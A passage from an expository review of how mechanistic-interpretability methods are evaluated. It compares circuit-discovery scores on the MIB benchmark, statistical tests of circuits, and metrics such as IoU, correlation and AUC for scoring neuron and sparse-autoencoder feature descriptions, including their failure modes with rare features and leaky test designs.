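|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 2.08 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| NAP-IG | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
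| Random | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Without the random circuits, the rank correlation between the CPR and CMD orderings is 0.89 on the indirect-object task and −0.11 on multiple choice. On multiple choice, NAP-IG is the best method under CPR and the second worst under CMD.

The two scores come from different circuits, though. The distance between f and 1, averaged over all sizes, can't be smaller than the distance between the average f and 1. A set of circuits with a CPR of 1.87 must therefore have a CMD of at least 0.87, but NAP-IG's is 0.33. Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for each score, keeping the components with the highest estimated effects for CPR and those with the largest effects in either direction for CMD. This is fair to the methods, since each goal calls for different components, but a high CPR and a low CMD therefore don't show that any single circuit is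 good at both.

Following Gupta and colleagues, they also trained a small transformer with a known indirect-object circuit and measured how well each method recovered its edges, using the area under the ROC curve. EAP-IG with inputs scored 0.71, no better than information flow routes and below EAP with mean ablation, which scored 0.78. Edge activation patching, which directly measures the effect of replacing each edge instead of estimating it, gave the most surprising result. It had the best CPR and CMD for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, but on the known circuit it scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse on some tasks because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. The known circuit is also in a different model, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. Still, a method that does well on both of MIB's main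 scores may do badly at identifying the right edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that different entries stood out under the two scores in a later competition based on the benchmark. An entry that averaged the edge scores of several methods had the strongest CPR results. Another, which discarded edges whose estimated effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, had especially strong CMD results. But only three combinations of model and task have results for both entries. The second entry's CMD was better by only 0.01 on two of them, and the first entry had better CPR and CMD on the third.

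### Testing circuits against what a perfect one would do

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use statistical tests instead of ranking circuits by a score. The first test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The second checks whether the performance of what remains after removing the circuit is independent of the full model's. The third checks for unnecessary edges, whose removal matters no more than removing a random edge added to the circuit. Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the second and third, the Python circuit passed only the third, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and half from the Greater-Than circuit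 with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the first or second test means only that they found no significant departure from the ideal, so a flawed circuit could pass if there were too few examples. They did not measure how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random ones, a much easier standard. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size. The comparison was less reliable when Shi and colleagues removed circuits instead of keeping them. Removing the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than removing the circuit alone when the replacement values came from a slightly altered prompt. This odd result did not occur under zero ablation.

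## Scoring text descriptions of neurons

A circuit shows which components a task depends on, but not what each one responds to. A text description of a single unit, such as the "borzoi detector" label, is meant to provide that information. Anyone can run the model and record when the unit fires, which gives half of the reference. The evaluator must also determine where the concept is present and choose how to compare the two records.

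### Two lists and a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the scoring methods from 19 earlier studies into one framework, called NeuronEval. Each method uses a metric to compare two lists. The first records how strongly the neuron fires on each input in a dataset. The second records whether the described concept is present in each input, according to paid raters, existing labels or another model. Even the forced-choice task for visual features fits this framework, with example images in place of the text description.

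They treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. An input is a true positive (TP) if the neuron fires and the concept is present, a false negative (FN) if the neuron fires without the concept, and a false positive (FP) if the concept is present but the neuron stays off. Three of the metrics are

$$\mathrm{Recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \mathrm{Precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

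Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. Precision is the share of inputs matching the description on which the neuron fires. Intersection over union (IoU) falls both when the description misses firings and when it matches inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. Some earlier papers treat the concept as the ground truth and the neuron as the predictor, which swaps precision and recall.

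AUC is the chance that an input on which the neuron fires has a higher concept score than one on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. These four metrics all need a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. Pearson correlation needs none, because it uses the activations a and concept scores c directly, with means μ and standard deviations σ:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

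Oikarinen and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on pets, and a dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table adds AUC and correlation to their figures.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
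| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score because both cover every image on which the neuron fires. Precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. IoU gives all four descriptions different scores and ranks "pet" first. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because the concept is present in all six images and so never varies.

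The most common human evaluation shows raters the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score even if the neuron responded only to some animals. The method is popular partly because it takes less work, since raters don't have to look at the thousands of images that don't activate the neuron.

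### Features that rarely fire

AUC handled the six images well, but it can fail badly when a neuron fires on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and its description covers those 10 plus 10 others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of firings that the description covers and the share of non-firings that it excludes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10}+\frac{99{,}980}{99{,}990}\right)=0.99995$$

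AUC has the same value when the concept labels are yes or no. But because the description is twice as broad as it should be, IoU falls to 10/20, or 0.5, and correlation falls to 0.71.

The score of 0.99995 correctly measures how well the description distinguishes a random case where the neuron fires from a random case where it doesn't. But someone who reads "fires on pets" expects the neuron to fire when a pet appears, and this neuron would do so only half the time.

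Sparse autoencoders make this a practical problem, because most of their features are off on nearly every input. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows a feature from a related kind of network that a language-model judge described as the verb "search" and its variants. The description got a perfect score, yet the feature is off on the word "Search" in one of its example passages.

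### Halving and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors in the pets example into sanity checks for metrics. Both tests start with a description known or assumed to be correct and change its concept labels. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of them, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the description were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

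They ran the checks on vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order.

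The middle columns of the table give the share of real neurons for which the score fell, and the last column gives the results of a separate test on neurons with known concepts.

| Metric | Labels halved | Labels doubled | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
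| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

Deleting random labels leaves precision unchanged on average, so any rise or fall is due to chance, which explains the 45.7%. Spearman correlation does badly on both checks because it ranks every input. Most inputs neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept, so their order is mostly noise, but they largely determine the result.

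Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Balanced accuracy and AUC passed both checks on a set of bird photographs in which every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. An evaluator working with common concepts could therefore use these metrics safely, although few people know in advance how often a neuron will fire.

Adding random labels is also an artificial way to broaden a description. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced ImageNet classes with their real parent categories, but for none when they doubled the labels at random. The metric still failed the check, but it would catch more real mistakes than the random-label test suggests.

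### Oversampling the strongest activations

Top-and-random sampling is a common way to reduce the number of labels needed. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used it to score GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Half of the test passages came from the neuron's strongest activations and half were random. A language model read each description and predicted the neuron's activations, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Anthropic researchers used the same sampling with Spearman correlation to score sparse-autoencoder features.

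The version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 100,000 inputs, and its description covers those 200 plus 200 others. The correlation over the whole dataset is 0.71. But a sample of 25 random inputs has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 200 mistakes. In the other 95% of samples, the description predicts every activation correctly and gets a correlation of 1.

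Halving the labels is much easier to notice, because about half of the 25 strongest activations lose their label. Oversampling therefore makes correlation behave much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in 2023 that some descriptions that scored very high in OpenAI's study had fairly low F1 scores.

### Neurons with known concepts

The sanity checks show whether a score moves in the right direction, but not whether the right description in a list scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also used neurons whose correct descriptions were known, mostly neurons in the final layer of a classifier, which training pushes to signal a particular class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how well the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall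 curve (AUPRC) averaged over ten settings, is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09. The sanity checks predict these scores only roughly. For example, precision failed a check but scored 0.80, just below IoU at 0.81.

Recall's average of 0.67 also depends on the mix of settings tested, because its score varies widely with the list of candidates. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, recall scored 0.999 when the neurons and candidates were single classes. When Oikarinen and colleagues added broader categories, and neurons to represent them, recall fell to 0.08, while IoU scored 0.88 and correlation 0.94.

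Passing the sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient, as cosine similarity shows. It passed both and came second on the known concepts. But when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every neuron activation in one model, its score on that model fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric's score changed. The added constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first.

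Hidden neurons may also behave differently from final-layer ones. A hidden neuron can respond to several unrelated things, or to a visual pattern with no name, in which case no candidate description is correct. The sanity checks partly address this because they included hidden neurons, but for those neurons Oikarinen and colleagues had to define the "correct" concept as the one with the highest IoU. That definition may have favored IoU, although correlation did just as well on the same neurons.

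### Measuring correlation with human raters

Correlation requires labels for inputs on which the neuron stays off, and human labeling is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three raters label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per description.

Rater error is just as serious. Their raters gave wrong answers about 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 50 of the 50,000 images, then with one rater per image, the raters would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Even a perfect description would then correlate poorly with its neuron.

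They reduced the cost by favoring images for which the neuron's activation was unusual and SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, predicted that the concept was present. They then weighted each answer to correct for this uneven selection, which top-and-random scoring doesn't do, and combined the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate. With 90 images and two raters per description, scoring 1,000 descriptions cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

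The study compared five description methods on 200 neurons from two vision models. Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to each neuron's whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, 0.195. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.160, and the other three, including two based on large language models, scored between 0.120 and 0.125.

SigLIP may have helped the winner, Linear Explanations, because this version of the method also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions. With SigLIP's estimates included in the labels, Linear Explanations led the runner-up by 0.029 on one model and 0.052 on the other. With the human labels alone, it still came first on both models, but its leads fell to 0.021 and 0.028, and the runner-up on the first model changed. These leads are little more than the standard errors of the individual averages, which ranged from 0.011 to 0.018.

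### Balanced samples in sparse-autoencoder research

In the usual procedure for sparse autoencoders, one language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). Many evaluators test equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and inactive. Quirke and colleagues chose F1 because features are off far more often than they are on, but they calculated it on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four of each and takes the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups. SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the share of correct predictions as its score, according to the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

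A balanced sample removes most of the benefit of F1. For the example neuron that fires on 10 inputs in 100,000, the true F1 is 0.67. But only one inactive input in 10,000 matches the description, so a random sample of 50 would include one about 0.5% of the time, and F1 would be 1 in nearly every test. Weighting the inactive inputs more heavily would not help when the sample contains no mistakes, so the evaluator also has to look for inputs that match the description.

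*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) does this by having a language model write new prompts. Some fit the description and should activate the feature, while others are close in meaning but don't fit it and should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If the prompts resembled the inputs in the example, half of those fitting the description would fail to activate the feature, so the score could be at most 0.67. For a pets neuron described as "dog", prompts about cats would expose the error. If the feature also fires on something unrelated, such as legal contracts, the test would probably miss it, because the model writes prompts close to the description.

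A metric that passes the sanity checks can still give unstable results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features after changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They measured stability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. Across random draws, this share was about zero for correlation on both language models they tested. For AUC, used to score predictions about whole passages, it was 0.18 and 0.07, also poor. When only the wording changed, correlation was very stable, at 0.86 and 0.93. The instability therefore seems to come mainly from which examples the evaluator draws.

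Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder. Average scores were fairly steady, but under most metrics the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as often as expected by chance. Anyone using the scores to choose particular features should therefore repeat the draw first.

How evaluators average scores over features can also reverse a ranking. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary features with features that can only be on or off. The on-off features scored as well or better when all features counted equally, but slightly worse when features were weighted by how often they fired. Some of the on-off features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. Both averages are legitimate, since the equal weighting describes a typical feature and the frequency weighting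 describes a typical activation.

### Scoring well without the description

A test's design can also reveal its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. In the fuzzing task, a language model receives passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. For features from GPT-2 small, passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active, so the number of marks gave a clue to the answer.

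A rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen gave this rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks in the inactive passages. A second rule without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

Top-and-random sampling also leaks information. OpenAI's published files list the five passages with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, a rule that used only the order of the passages reached an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for the predictions GPT-4 made from the descriptions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so its measured advantage is probably too high.

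The descriptions may still be useful. On ordinary passages cut at random points, a scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions of other features. Chen didn't show that the language models exploited the clues or that any published ranking was wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the description scores 0.90, so Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score beside every score.

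### What a neuron does to the output

All these metrics score a description by how well it predicts what activates a neuron. An output-based description instead covers how the neuron changes the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so its output-based description would be "war" rather than "business competition".

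They tested whether each description matched both what activated the feature and how the feature affected the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random features. They asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

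Descriptions based on the inputs that most strongly activate a feature generally did better on the input test. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes generally did better on the output test, where they passed for 56.5% of one group of Gemma-2 features, compared with 49.2% for the input-based ones. The tests measure different things, so both could work perfectly and still rank the descriptions differently. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

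The input test is lenient, though. "Dog", "pet" and "animal" would probably all pass it for the pets neuron, since sentences about any of them should activate the neuron more than sentences about furniture. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that the descriptions have the right scope.

How often the two sides differ depends on what counts as the same meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 features by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, one description generalised the other or the two complemented each other. Liu and colleagues found different meanings on the two sides for 70.7% of the features they could describe reliably on both. In one of their examples, a feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute".

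"Cats" is the useful description of that feature for detecting when a model is reading about cats, but "cute" is more useful to someone who plans to amplify it. They could not predict the effect of amplifying the feature from its high correlation with the presence of cats.
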